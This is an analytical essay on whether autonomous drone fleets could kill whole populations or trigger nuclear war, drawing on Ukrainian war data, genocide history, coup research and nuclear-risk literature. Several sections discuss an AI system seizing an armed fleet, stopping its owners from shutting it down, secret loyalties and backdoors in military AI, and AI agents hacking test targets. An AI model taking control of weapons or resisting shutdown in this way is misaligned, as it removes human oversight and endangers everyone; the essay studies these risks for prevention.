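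Most of the drones also attacked vehicles, positions and other drones, so a fleet that attacked only people would need fewer than 25 drones per death. If each of the 820,000 hits had struck one person and half of those people had died, each death would have taken about seven drones. On this evidence, Aguirre's ratio is too low by a factor of four to twelve. With his own price and allowance for delivery, each death would cost roughly $1,500 to $5,000 instead of $400. If the drones cost $500 each, as Choussat says real ones do, killing 100,000 people would cost about $700 million to $2.5 billion. That sum is easily affordable for a large state but beyond the means of a terrorist group.

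### Soldiers and civilians as targets

Soldiers at a front are in some ways harder to kill than people in a city. They expect drones, dig in, carry jammers and shotguns, and spread out. Firsov says Russian assault groups shrank from 30–50 men early in the war to 2–4, because drones watch the whole line of contact. Civilians lack this training and equipment, and they gather in markets, stations and queues.

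In other ways soldiers are easier targets. They assault across open ground that reconnaissance drones watch all day, and they can't leave. The drone pilots attacking them sit a few kilometres away with fresh supplies of drones. Civilians are mostly indoors, usually live far from any launch site, and can flee. Front-line hit rates therefore can't simply be applied to a city, where they could be too high or too low. The first minutes of a surprise attack on a crowd would probably be deadlier than the front, while a long campaign against people who had taken cover might be much less deadly.

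The most direct evidence available comes from Ukrainian towns close to the front. According to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, up from 226 and 1,528 in 2024. They caused about 23 per cent of the 2,514 civilian deaths it verified that year. Only about 15 per cent of the people they hit died, so the assumption that each successful drone kills one person seems too high. However, one drone can injure several people, and many of the injured survived because ambulances and hospitals were still working. A larger share of the wounded would die if an attack struck thousands of people in an hour.

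The worst of these attacks took place around Kherson, a southern city that faces Russian positions across the river Dnipro. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which reports to the UN Human Rights Council, concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had committed the crime against humanity of murder there. Since July 2024 they had used drones to attack civilians along more than 100 kilometres of the river's right bank, killing nearly 150. The pilots could see that they were attacking people on foot, on bicycles, in cars and in ambulances. The commission also found two war crimes: attacks on civilians, and outrages upon personal dignity, because Russian channels published videos of the victims.

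In October 2025 the commission extended its findings to attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river, across three provinces. It also found that the attacks amounted to a second crime against humanity, the forcible transfer of population, because they had driven thousands of people from their homes. By then drones had killed more than 200 civilians in the area and injured about 2,000.

Kherson shows that an army will deliberately use small drones against civilians for months, but not that drones can destroy a population. In well over a year, an army with an ample supply of drones killed a few hundred people in a region where tens of thousands still lived, and many others left. Each attack needed a pilot, though, and autonomy would remove that limit. Russia also seems to have wanted to empty the area, which didn't require killing everyone.

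### Distance, weather and walls

Batteries store little energy for their weight, so small drones don't fly far. In 2018 Turchin estimated that they could fly for about ten minutes and cover one or two kilometres, so something much larger and more expensive would have to bring them close to their victims. He thought a range of 1,000 kilometres seemed achievable for small fuel-powered drones. Eight years later, FPV drones commonly fly ten or twenty kilometres, while drones that fly close to 1,000 kilometres are still several metres long, cost tens of thousands of dollars and mostly attack buildings. Nobody yet mass-produces a drone that is cheap, small and long-ranged.

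Distance is a much greater obstacle to thousands of attacks than to one. In June 2025, after about a year and a half of preparation, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from inside Russia and struck air bases deep in the country. The operation showed that drones' short range does not protect places far from a front. But in Aguirre's example, killing 100,000 people takes at least 200,000 drones, about 1,700 times as many, and preparations on that scale would be much harder to hide. Maas and colleagues doubt that any group other than a state could prepare an attack of global size without detection.

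Weight is a further obstacle. Turchin calculated that a billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes and that only large cargo ships could deliver them. At the same weight per drone, the 16 billion needed at Aguirre's success rate would weigh 1.6 million tonnes, even without the vehicles to carry them inland. The FPV drones now in use are many times heavier. Turchin thought people on very remote islands might survive.

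Rain, fog, ice and strong wind keep small drones from flying or block their cameras' view. Jajcay says weather was one of the main reasons his team turned down missions, and in November 2025 Russian troops used thick fog to move into the city of Pokrovsk while visibility was poor for Ukrainian drones. An attacker planning a single massacre can wait for a clear day, but in a campaign lasting months across several climates, bad weather would repeatedly give people time to move and find food.

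Buildings protect more people than weather does. *The National Human Activity Pattern Survey* (Klepeis et al., 2001) found that Americans spent 87 per cent of their time inside buildings and about 6 per cent in vehicles. At that rate, about 70,000 people in a city of a million are outdoors on average, with more at midday and far fewer at night. If drones reached only people in the open, a surprise attack that killed all of them would still leave more than nine in ten inhabitants alive.

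A sceptic commenting on Aguirre's post argued that drones starting from one point at 20 kilometres an hour would need half an hour to reach targets ten kilometres away. Long before that, the noise and phone alerts would have sent everyone else indoors, and the drones would run out of energy within minutes. The sceptic added that people who expected such attacks could build covers over pavements, carry helmets or umbrellas, and go out less.

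This argument is persuasive for a single cheap swarm, but less so for a larger force. Drones in Ukraine already fly through doors and windows, and in the film "Slaughterbots" heavier drones blast holes in walls to let smaller ones in. The attacker would still lose drones, time and surprise by entering buildings. A warning also helps only people who have shelter to go to, and residents of a tent camp or an informal settlement may have no solid wall nearby.

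People with supplies can shelter for weeks. During the siege of Mariupol in 2022, hundreds of civilians lived under the Azovstal steelworks for up to two months. Turchin was therefore too pessimistic about people with supplies when he thought they couldn't survive in their basements for more than a few days, leaving billions with no real defence against a worldwide attack. He is right, though, that shelter only postpones the danger if drones can wait outside, since people need water and food. But a battery-powered drone can't stay in the air for days, and if it lands to save energy, people nearby have time to find and destroy it.

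### What defences achieve

Jamming is one of the main reasons so many FPV drones fail, but it is much less effective against a drone that finds its own target. The front-line failure rate therefore probably overstates how many drones a fully autonomous fleet would lose to jamming, though such a fleet would also make mistakes that a pilot would not.

Physical defences can work whether or not a drone uses a radio link. Scharre told Breaking Defense that small drones were vulnerable to nets, high-powered microwaves and other drones, and that "bullets work pretty well". Kherson has hung nets over streets, and both armies have covered long stretches of road near the front. Nets cost little and work without electricity or warning, but they protect only the places they cover.

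Ukraine increasingly relies on interceptor drones, small aircraft that ram larger ones or explode beside them. According to Struck-Feshchenko's *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%* (2026), Syrskyi reported that Ukraine had downed 3,500 drones in May 2026 and said he expected jet-powered models to make up half of Russia's drone strikes. LB.ua puts Russia's launches that month at 8,000. The two totals may not cover the same types of drone, so they don't give an interception rate. They do show that a defence can destroy thousands of drones a month while many others still get through, and the attacker is responding with faster aircraft.

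Weapons that disable many drones at once would matter most against a swarm, and they have done well in tests. Epirus, an American company, reported that its Leonidas microwave weapon brought down 49 drones with one pulse in August 2025. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in April 2025 that a radio-wave weapon had defeated more than 100 drones over a series of trials, at about ten pence a shot. Lasers must hit targets one at a time, but they are accurate and cheap to fire. In November 2025 the ministry announced that its DragonFire laser had shot down drones flying at up to 650 kilometres an hour. Makers and governments ran these trials themselves, on test ranges, against a known threat from a known direction. Very few such weapons are in service, they have a short range, and fog or rain weakens lasers.

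Coverage is the larger problem because, as Choussat notes, the defender must guard every place, while an attacker can send everything to one and overwhelm the interceptors there. Cost also favours the attacker. According to Katola, Ukrainian intelligence regards Russia's huge drone order as a systematic attempt to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. A wealthy country might protect its capital and leave a hundred smaller cities undefended.

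An attacker that wanted to kill everyone would lose much of this advantage, because it too would have to be everywhere. The drones it concentrated on one city would be unavailable for the next, and governments elsewhere could meanwhile turn their factories to defence. Defences would therefore probably work better against the long campaign that extinction would require than against a surprise massacre, at least in countries that can afford them.

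### The argument over "Slaughterbots"

Most of these points first came up in a dispute over the 2017 film. Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, attacked the film in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published by the think tank he worked for, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He called the film effective propaganda and "very much science fiction". Russell, Aguirre, Ariel Conn and the physicist Max Tegmark replied in January 2018 with *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*.

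Scharre agreed that the technology existed, and even thought that nobody could keep terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, but he objected to the scale of the attacks in the film. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his list of four assumptions behind the film, which he thought ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

One disputed claim was that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction. In Turchin's summary, Russell and his co-authors replied that states might well have reasons to build large drone forces. The past two years give both sides some support. Governments now buy small attack drones by the million, which few people expected in 2017, but they buy them to fight armies, and no government is known to have built a fleet for killing a city's inhabitants.

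Scharre also rejected the film's assumption that there was no effective defence. He pointed out that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or catch small drones, and that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. He answered the scene in which drones breach walls by saying that defenders could use several layers of protection. Russell and his co-authors thought defence against small drones was difficult. Most FPV drones fail, so Scharre was right that countermeasures would work. But defence has proved harder than he made it sound, since two armies with every incentive to stop drones still suffer most of their casualties from them.

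The remaining two assumptions are that governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks. Russell and his co-authors thought terrorists could obtain drones in great numbers and coordinate them. So far the evidence supports Scharre. Armed groups in several countries use drones, and the Houthis in Yemen launch long-range ones, but no terrorist group has killed people on a mass scale with a swarm. The Houthis are also hardly an ordinary terrorist group, since they govern territory and receive weapons from Iran. This record is less reassuring than it was in 2018 because more drones are now in circulation.

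In the 2020 debate under Aguirre's post, the sceptic remarked that three years after the film nobody seemed to be developing such drones in public, which suggested they weren't so easy to make or so useful. A defender of the post answered that the film was a warning about the future, that nuclear war hadn't happened either, and that Turkey's Kargu drone already came close. Events since then have weakened the sceptic's doubts about how easy such drones are to make much more than his doubts about how useful they are.

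The defender replied that the sceptic, in arguing about range, warning and shelter, had assumed that attackers would improve little while expecting societies to protect every undefended place. Even if the protection worked, it would be expensive and people would live in fear. The sceptic answered that anyone who imagines better attackers should also imagine better defenders. That is partly fair, but the two need not improve at the same speed or in the same places. Ukraine's defences improved quickly because the country was under daily attack, a pressure that a city at peace doesn't face until it is first attacked.

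### Limits that may last and limits that may not

Production is no longer a firm limit on killing a million people, and price may also stop being one. Turchin thought drones could become a global catastrophic risk only if they cost less than a dollar, defences lagged behind, the great powers adopted swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians, and more general AI arrived late compared with narrow AI and manufacturing. The first condition is far from met, since the drones that armies buy cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. But it may be stricter than necessary, because Turchin was estimating the cost of killing everyone, and an attacker who wanted a million deaths could afford to pay much more per drone.

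Software could remove two limits on drones, their need for pilots and their vulnerability to jamming, without any change to the airframe. Both limits could weaken within a few years, and they explain a good part of the difference between what drones do now and what Aguirre feared.

Physics and geography also limit the killing. Better batteries can extend a drone's flight, but a heavier load will still shorten its range. Millions of tonnes of machines would need ships and vehicles to move them, walls would stop or slow small aircraft, and some people would be on islands or in mountain valleys. These obstacles matter little in an attack on one crowded district in clear weather, but a great deal in an attempt to reach a whole country.

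Defences fit neither group, because their strength depends on what people choose to build. Nets, shelters, interceptors and microwave weapons all exist, but a successful trial elsewhere does not protect a city that has not installed them.

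## How an armed fleet could be turned on a whole population

A fleet of attack drones could kill a whole population only if a government ordered the killing, a fault misdirected the drones, or an enemy or an AI system took control of them from their owner. A government order is by far the best documented of these dangers, because governments have tried to kill whole populations before.

### Killing without willing killers

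Past genocides took many people to carry out. In *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, the political scientist Scott Straus (2004) estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in killing Rwanda's Tutsi in 1994, equivalent to 14 to 17 per cent of the country's adult Hutu men. Estimates of the dead run from about 500,000 to 800,000, or two to five for each participant.

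In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat this dependence on people as a restraint. Soldiers can refuse an order, pity civilians or tire, but automated weapons do none of these things.

Soldiers' refusal to kill has been a weak check on mass killing, however. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows a German police battalion of about 500 men in occupied Poland. Before its first massacre, at Józefów in July 1942, the commander offered to excuse men who did not feel up to the task, and about a dozen stepped forward. More dropped out later, but Browning thinks no more than 20 per cent avoided killing, and the battalion went on to shoot at least 38,000 Jews. Refusal by senior officers can fail too. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing, and the army went in without him.

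Leaks did little to stop the killing either. Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who had watched a gassing at the Belzec death camp, described it to a Swedish diplomat in August 1942. Sweden did not pass his account to the Allies until after the war.

Benjamin Valentino argues in *Final Solutions* (2004) that mass killing never needed broad participation, and that a small group of leaders, a fairly small number of armed men and a passive public have usually been enough. At the Treblinka death camp, for example, 25 to 35 Germans and Austrians and 90 to 150 auxiliary guards killed about 900,000 people, roughly 5,000 to 8,000 per staff member. But the camp also relied on thousands of policemen, officials and railway workers, who emptied the ghettos and ran the trains.

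Autonomous weapons could replace much of that second group, because they would look for people where they live instead of waiting for someone to bring them. Ukrainian figures suggest 7 to 25 drones per death, so killing 500,000 people would take roughly 3.5 to 12.5 million drones, or four to fifteen months of Ukraine's entire output. If one person could prepare and launch 100 drones a day, 350 to 1,250 people could launch them all in a hundred days, the length of the Rwandan genocide. The launch rate is a guess and the calculation leaves out factory workers, but even if the estimate is ten times too low, at most 12,500 people would knowingly take part, down from about 200,000.

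A regime with a mass following gains little from an autonomous armed fleet, because it can already recruit killers. The fleet would make more difference to a leader or faction that could never recruit them. Maas and colleagues doubt that autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe soon, but they list genocide and mass repression inside a country among the cases that need more study.

A government that kills on purpose still wants some people to survive, if only its own supporters. Deliberate killing could therefore destroy most of a group or a country, but it doesn't lead to extinction unless the weapons also kill the people the government meant to spare.

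### Armies that obey a few people

A small faction would first need the fleet to obey it. Anyone seizing power has so far needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways that AI systems doing the same work could remove that need. Leaders could build systems that are openly loyal to them alone, insiders could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the state, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. The faction wouldn't have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

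*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which draws on the same work, adds that even dictators currently have to rely on other people, but a dictator with a totally loyal force of drones and robots could put down any uprising. A leader already in office could also use such a force against the constitution, which the paper calls a "self-coup".

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in a January 2026 essay. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he accepts that fully autonomous weapons have legitimate uses in defending democracies, but worries mainly that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reports his example of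 one leader commanding ten million drones. That number is an illustration, though it matches what Ukraine now makes in a year. Critics including the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuse Amodei of exaggerating risks to win rules that hurt his competitors, which he denies. Even if they are right about his motives, that wouldn't refute the argument, which people with less commercial interest have also made.

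Nobody has carried out such a coup, and no army has replaced enough of its soldiers with machines to make one possible. Ukraine's drones need tens of thousands of pilots and other specialists, any of whom could refuse orders. The evidence for the argument comes from coups that failed because people refused. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha Group, an elite commando unit, declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Autonomous weapons would have carried out the same order unless someone had designed them to reject it.

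It is an open question whether designers could or should do that. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for the kind of disobedience people show. The paper suggests that countries might be wise to insist that their adversaries keep people in control of their forces. Even a country that distrusts the other side's soldiers could want this if it thinks a machine pursuing military objectives without compassion would be worse.

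Commercial AI offers an early example of a written duty to refuse. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models instructs them to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that the constitution doesn't govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. The military versions therefore lack this protection, even though refusal would matter most in military use.

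A weapon with a duty to refuse unlawful orders can also refuse a lawful one by mistake, and its owner would find it hard to tell a justified refusal from a malfunction. Armies will be reluctant to buy such a weapon. Requiring several people from separate institutions to agree before a fleet can attack would restore some of the earlier human check without relying on the machine's judgement.

### Factories, mechanics and the people who remain

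The usual reply to fears of a private robot army is that machines also depend on people. Dubber and Lazar (2025) note in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a physical weapon needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, and can do only limited damage before it runs out. They conclude that a single rogue weapon would be more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. They are arguing that cyberweapons, which don't have these limits, are more dangerous, but the point about supplies holds regardless.

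The need for crews and supplies is the strongest limit on large aircraft that return to base. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. A small drone that destroys itself on impact needs no mechanic after launch and carries all its ammunition. For such weapons, the need for supplies limits how long the killing can go on but hardly limits the first wave, which can be as large as the stockpile.

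The workers' power to stop a massacre also depends on what they know and whom the fleet is killing. People who build drones for a foreign war have no reason to strike before the drones turn on civilians. They might strike afterwards if they belong to the group under attack or sympathise with it. When the victims are a minority, workers may well carry on, as most German railwaymen did during the Holocaust. The more of humanity a faction tries to kill, the fewer willing workers it has left. To kill everyone, it would need factories, power stations and repair shops that run without people, which no country has.

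Dependence on human labour therefore protects strongly against an order to kill everyone, but only weakly against genocide. This protection will weaken further as factories automate, which researchers who study AI-enabled coups expect to happen alongside the automation of armies.

### One fault in every machine

A fleet might also attack people nobody meant to kill. Unlike human soldiers, who make different mistakes from one another, a million drones running the same software can all make the same mistake at the same moment. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

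Suppose a country has a million armed drones, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of attacking the wrong people. If the errors are independent, the country should expect about one bad attack a year, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is about one in nine million. Now suppose the whole risk comes from one flaw that every drone shares. Nearly every year passes without a bad attack, but once in a million years, on average, all million drones attack the wrong people together. The average is still one bad attack a year, but only the shared flaw can cause a massacre, and a long record of quiet years can't rule out such a flaw.

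Real fleets have both kinds of error. The risk also changes over time, because each software update can introduce a new flaw or trigger an old one.

In the largest recent example, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update on 19 July 2024, and by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost services for hours or days. The company was trying to protect its customers, and the update reached millions of machines so quickly because fast updates are part of good security.

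Automated weapons have had shared flaws too. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 US soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (US General Accounting Office, 1992) traced the failure to a small timing error in the software that grew the longer the system ran. After about 100 hours, the battery was searching the wrong part of the sky for the missile. Every battery with that software had the flaw, but it showed only where crews had left the system on for days. The Army had already written a correction, which arrived the day after the attack.

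Both failures stopped machines from working, as software faults usually do. An attack drone with such a fault would crash or never take off. To turn a fleet on a population, a fault would have to leave the drones able to fly, navigate and pick out targets, and change only whom or where they attack. Few faults would do that, but misclassification is one. In March 2003 a Patriot missile battery near the border between Iraq and Kuwait identified a returning British jet as an enemy missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down an American navy jet. A fleet programmed to attack anyone it classed as an enemy combatant could similarly misclassify every man in a city.

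The drones would also have to be armed and ready to launch without further human help. Most drones in Ukraine arrive at the front in boxes, and soldiers attach the batteries and weapons by hand, so a bad update could hardly send them at anyone. Fleets kept in automated launchers would be more dangerous. Ukraine also buys from hundreds of manufacturers, which makes it less likely that one flaw affects all its drones, although many of the drones share components and basic flight software. Militaries have good reasons to choose identical drones, which are easier to train on, repair and update, but doing so gives up some of this protection. Sending an update to a small part of the fleet first would catch many faults, but not those that appear only in a real war.

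Automated forces of different states could also misread a situation and start fighting one another. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case in which machines retaliate by fixed rules and keep fighting even as the people they were meant to defend die out. Leaders hesitate to stop the war because doing so would make them look weak. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this scenario is. To keep fighting, the armies would need supplies long after the people who now provide them had begun to die.

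In Turchin's scenario for accidental extinction, general AI arrives late, states build enormous drone stockpiles, and someone accidentally issues a command to attack all humans. He thought about 1 per cent was a fair estimate for this chain of events, but he doesn't show how he reached that number. Elsewhere he compares an accidental launch to the near-misses of the nuclear age, but he cites no case that involved drones. His estimate is best read as his sense that the risk is small but not negligible.

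### Seizure by outsiders

Malicious commands can reach a fleet through the same routes as faulty updates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions slipped in by insiders, and cyberwarfare as ways to take over an automated military. The possible culprits it names include staff at the companies that build the systems, as well as foreign enemies.

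To kill a population in this way, an attacker would need access to most of a fleet at once, would have to remain unnoticed until the drones were in the air, and would need them to accept the new orders. Nobody is known to have done this with armed drones on any scale. The public record consists of smaller compromises, several of them disputed:

| Year | What happened | What the intruder gained |
|---|---|---|
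| 2009 | US forces found that Iraqi militants had recorded unencrypted video from American drones | Sight of the video, but no control |
| 2011 | A computer virus infected the ground stations of US drones at an air base in Nevada | No known control; the Air Force called it a nuisance |
| 2011 | Iran captured a US surveillance drone and claimed to have taken over its navigation | One unarmed aircraft; US officials blamed a malfunction |
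| 2020 | Investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden code in updates from the software firm SolarWinds | A possible way into about 18,000 organisations, of which it exploited far fewer |

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (US Government Accountability Office, 2018) reported that the Pentagon's own testers found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. Using fairly simple tools, they took control of some systems and mostly went unnoticed. The tests show that expensive military systems can be as easy to break into as ordinary ones. An enemy might not be able to do the same from outside, however, because testers often start with some access and the Pentagon has had years to fix what they found.

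In September 2024 Israel detonated explosives it had hidden in thousands of pagers and radios that the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah used and trusted, killing dozens of people and wounding about 3,000. Israel had arranged the devices' manufacture, so it didn't have to seize them from anyone. But the operation shows that a capable state can compromise thousands of an enemy's devices and keep the secret until it chooses to act.

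If an autonomous drone has no radio link, nobody can hijack it by radio in flight, so an intruder would have to compromise it earlier, at the factory or through an update. The owner would also have no way to call it back.

Most intruders skilled enough to take over a large fleet are states. A state at war usually gains more by disabling an enemy's fleet than by turning it on the enemy's civilians, because a massacre would invite retaliation in kind. If outsiders do take over a large fleet, they will therefore most likely disable it.

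### An AI system with aims of its own

An AI system might seize weapons for reasons that no government shares. Philosophers and computer scientists who worry about this have mostly imagined a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything. Turchin says that Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky assume such a system would design and build its own weapons. He objects that a less capable system might not have time for that, and would use whatever weapons it found.

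A large standing fleet of robotic weapons lowers the intelligence an AI system would need to kill everyone. Turchin illustrates this with a program of a few lines that finds a human, kills the human and repeats. Armies would already have done the difficult work of building the machines, teaching them to recognise people and stationing them around the world. He expects armies to send robotic forces even to remote regions to hunt terrorists, which would make people there much easier to reach.

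The task is harder than the short program suggests. The system would have to break into many separate military networks, stop their owners from shutting the weapons down and keep the fleet supplied, all of which takes far more skill than choosing targets. If its goals included its own survival, it would also need people to provide electricity, chips and repairs. It would then have a reason not to kill them until machines could do that work, and by that time it would probably be much more capable than the system Turchin has in mind.

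A standing fleet of armed drones adds to the danger from an AI system that is good enough to take over the fleet but not good enough to invent a weapon. Some people object that banning armed drones wouldn't protect anyone from a very capable system. This is convincing about a superintelligence, which could instead design a disease, persuade people to act for it or start a war between states. How much the less capable system matters depends on how long AI stays at that level. If it lasts a few months, armies will hardly have time to build such fleets, while a decade would give them plenty.

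An AI system may gain control of an armed fleet without breaking into it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a slower loss of control, in which commanders keep finding that AI systems are faster and perhaps cheaper than people and hand over one task after another. The operations then become too complex for anyone to supervise properly. In the extreme case, the systems put military aims ahead of human welfare, although nobody decided that they should.

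AI agents have already shown some of the skill a system would need if it had to break in. Grey and Segerie describe a study by Fang and colleagues (2024) in which agents working without human guidance hacked 73 per cent of their test targets.

That result is mainly relevant to the first step of Turchin's scenario, gaining access. It weakens the argument that an AI system would need superhuman ability to get into a poorly protected military network. It provides little evidence about whether the system could keep control of a fleet while trained people tried to take it back.

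### Terrorist groups

Most authors think terrorists, who feature heavily in popular accounts of killer drones, are the least able to kill a whole population. Evidence from Ukraine suggests that a terrorist group could not afford an attack that killed even 100,000 people and would struggle to prepare one in secret. Maas and colleagues consider it unlikely that any non-state group could carry out such attacks on a global scale.

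Maas and colleagues also consider shortcuts. A group might attack power plants, shipping canals or other sites whose loss would disrupt whole regions. Such attacks don't seem to need autonomous weapons, and Maas and colleagues think it unclear whether they could cause a million deaths. Hacking into a state's fleet and taking it over would spare a group the expense of building one, but few groups have the skills to do it.

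Few terrorists want to kill everyone, since most claim to defend a people, a faith or a territory. The best-known exception is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which prepared for the end of the world. Although it had thousands of followers, great wealth and trained scientists, its worst attack, on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killed just over a dozen people.

A group with such aims would also have better options than drones. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin ranks biological weapons and cyberattacks as the near-term dangers, partly because AI lowers the barriers to acquiring them, and puts autonomous drones in an intermediate group. He acknowledges that his ratings are first impressions, but a contagious disease, unlike a drone, spreads by itself.

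Turchin disagrees in part, because he thinks many small states and terrorist groups are more likely to build drones than one superpower is to build a gigantic fleet, and that together they could own enough drones to kill almost everyone. That would require thousands of groups with different enemies to all attack civilians, and to keep attacking after governments began hunting them. Many local massacres are a more plausible result.

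*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the longer-term possibility that a non-state group could build an automated military from scratch. The group would need factories that run with little human labour and that private parties can own. With them, it would have the industrial power of a state, and the reasons for ranking terrorists last would no longer apply to it.

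## How autonomous weapons could start or widen a nuclear war

A fleet of drones far too small to kill a million people could still help start a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, rate this danger well above that of swarms. Nobody is known to have a swarm that could kill a million people, but several states have for decades had nuclear weapons that could. By one estimate they cite, the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the countries it targeted, not counting deaths from any nuclear winter. AI could raise the chance that a government uses such weapons, even though it wouldn't make them more destructive.

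### Drones, advisers and launch systems

Arguments about AI and nuclear war often mix up three kinds of system. Autonomous conventional weapons, such as drones that select their own targets, carry no nuclear warheads. AI advisory systems summarise intelligence or recommend actions to a commander, who still decides. Automated nuclear command would give software a part in ordering a nuclear strike.

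Drones, AI advisers and automated command could each contribute to a nuclear war. A drone could start a fight, or destroy something its owner never meant to attack. An adviser could mislead a leader about what the enemy is doing. Of the three, only automated command could launch nuclear weapons without a leader's decision. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use. Such promises do not restrict drones or advisers.

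The best-known example of automated command is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", from the late Cold War. According to Maas and colleagues, officers could switch it on during a crisis. It would then launch the Soviet arsenal semi-automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, although a few human operators were still involved. Some American commentators want the United States to build an equivalent, but senior defence officials have ruled this out. One attraction is that an enemy may find an automated nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control, as experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggest (cited in Payne, *AI Arms and Influence*, 2026).

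### Six ways AI could raise the risk

Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI in, around or against nuclear forces could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. In some, a state escalates intentionally, striking because it expects to gain. The others involve unplanned escalation. A leader might act on false information, a third party might provoke two nuclear states into fighting, or human and machine errors might combine to cause a launch without a properly informed decision.

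The most direct way autonomous weapons could start or widen a nuclear war is if states let AI authorise launches or choose targets after a launch order. A sensor error could then lead to a nuclear strike with nobody able to catch it. This may also be the least likely route in the near term, because few states seem interested and the software would be hard to train, as there is little reliable imagery of targets such as mobile missile launchers.

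AI could also leave leaders less time to decide. If it speeds up conventional fighting, a president may have only minutes to check a warning, where once there would have been an hour, and may order a strike because of a mistake. This could happen even if the enemy's AI doesn't work, because a leader who wrongly believes it can win a war in minutes has the same reason to hurry.

Nuclear forces also depend on systems that people don't usually think of as nuclear, such as power grids, intelligence databases and the vehicles that move warheads. If AI manages a power grid and a fault blacks out a command post during a crisis, officers who suddenly lose contact with part of their force could mistake the blackout for the start of an attack.

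False information could have a similar effect. AI makes it easier to forge a video of missiles leaving their bases or a recording of a general's orders, and a government that believes the forgery may decide to strike first. A third country or a terrorist group could plant such a forgery to set two rivals against each other. Forgeries could also make leaders doubt a genuine message that a rival isn't about to attack.

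AI-assisted hacking could threaten nuclear command directly. Some networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a state that breaks into one to disrupt an enemy's tanks and aircraft may appear to be disabling the enemy's nuclear weapons. The victim might not be able to tell quickly who attacked or why. In 2023 Maas and colleagues knew of no evidence that states were systematically using AI-enabled cyberweapons, but AI systems have become much better at hacking since then.

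Finally, military AI could make nuclear weapons easier to find, and a state that expects to lose its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to use them early. Competition adds to the danger if it leads armies to deploy AI before they have made it safe.

Autonomous weapons play a large part in only two of the six, because they can shorten the time for decisions and can threaten nuclear forces. The other four could happen without autonomous weapons, so a ban on killer drones would leave much of the nuclear danger from military AI in place. Maas and colleagues rate that danger above the danger from swarms, but they are judging military AI as a whole and give no probabilities.

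### How a flash war could unfold

A flash war is fighting that starts or grows through the interaction of automated systems faster than people can intervene. Suppose two rival states patrol a disputed strait with armed drones that return fire automatically. One drone's software misclassifies a close pass as an attack, and the drone shoots down one from the other side. The nearest drones on that side fire back. The first state's system then strikes the ship that controls them, killing sailors. Each system has followed its own rules, but each response counts as a provocation under the other side's rules. Commanders learn of the fight minutes after it starts, and each side's records may appear to show that the other started it.

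For the clash to become a nuclear war, the fighting would first have to spread or damage something one side needs for its nuclear forces. A leader would then have to conclude that waiting was more dangerous than striking, and order a launch. Unless a state had automated its nuclear command, people would still make that decision, but in the middle of a war that they didn't yet understand and that had already killed some of their citizens.

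States might build such systems even if they recognised the danger. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre argues that commanders want to know what their own weapons will do, but an enemy who can predict a weapon's behaviour can defeat it. Each side therefore has a reason to make its weapons less predictable and also faster, which leaves people less chance to step in. Testing offers limited help because an army usually has only its own software to practise against.

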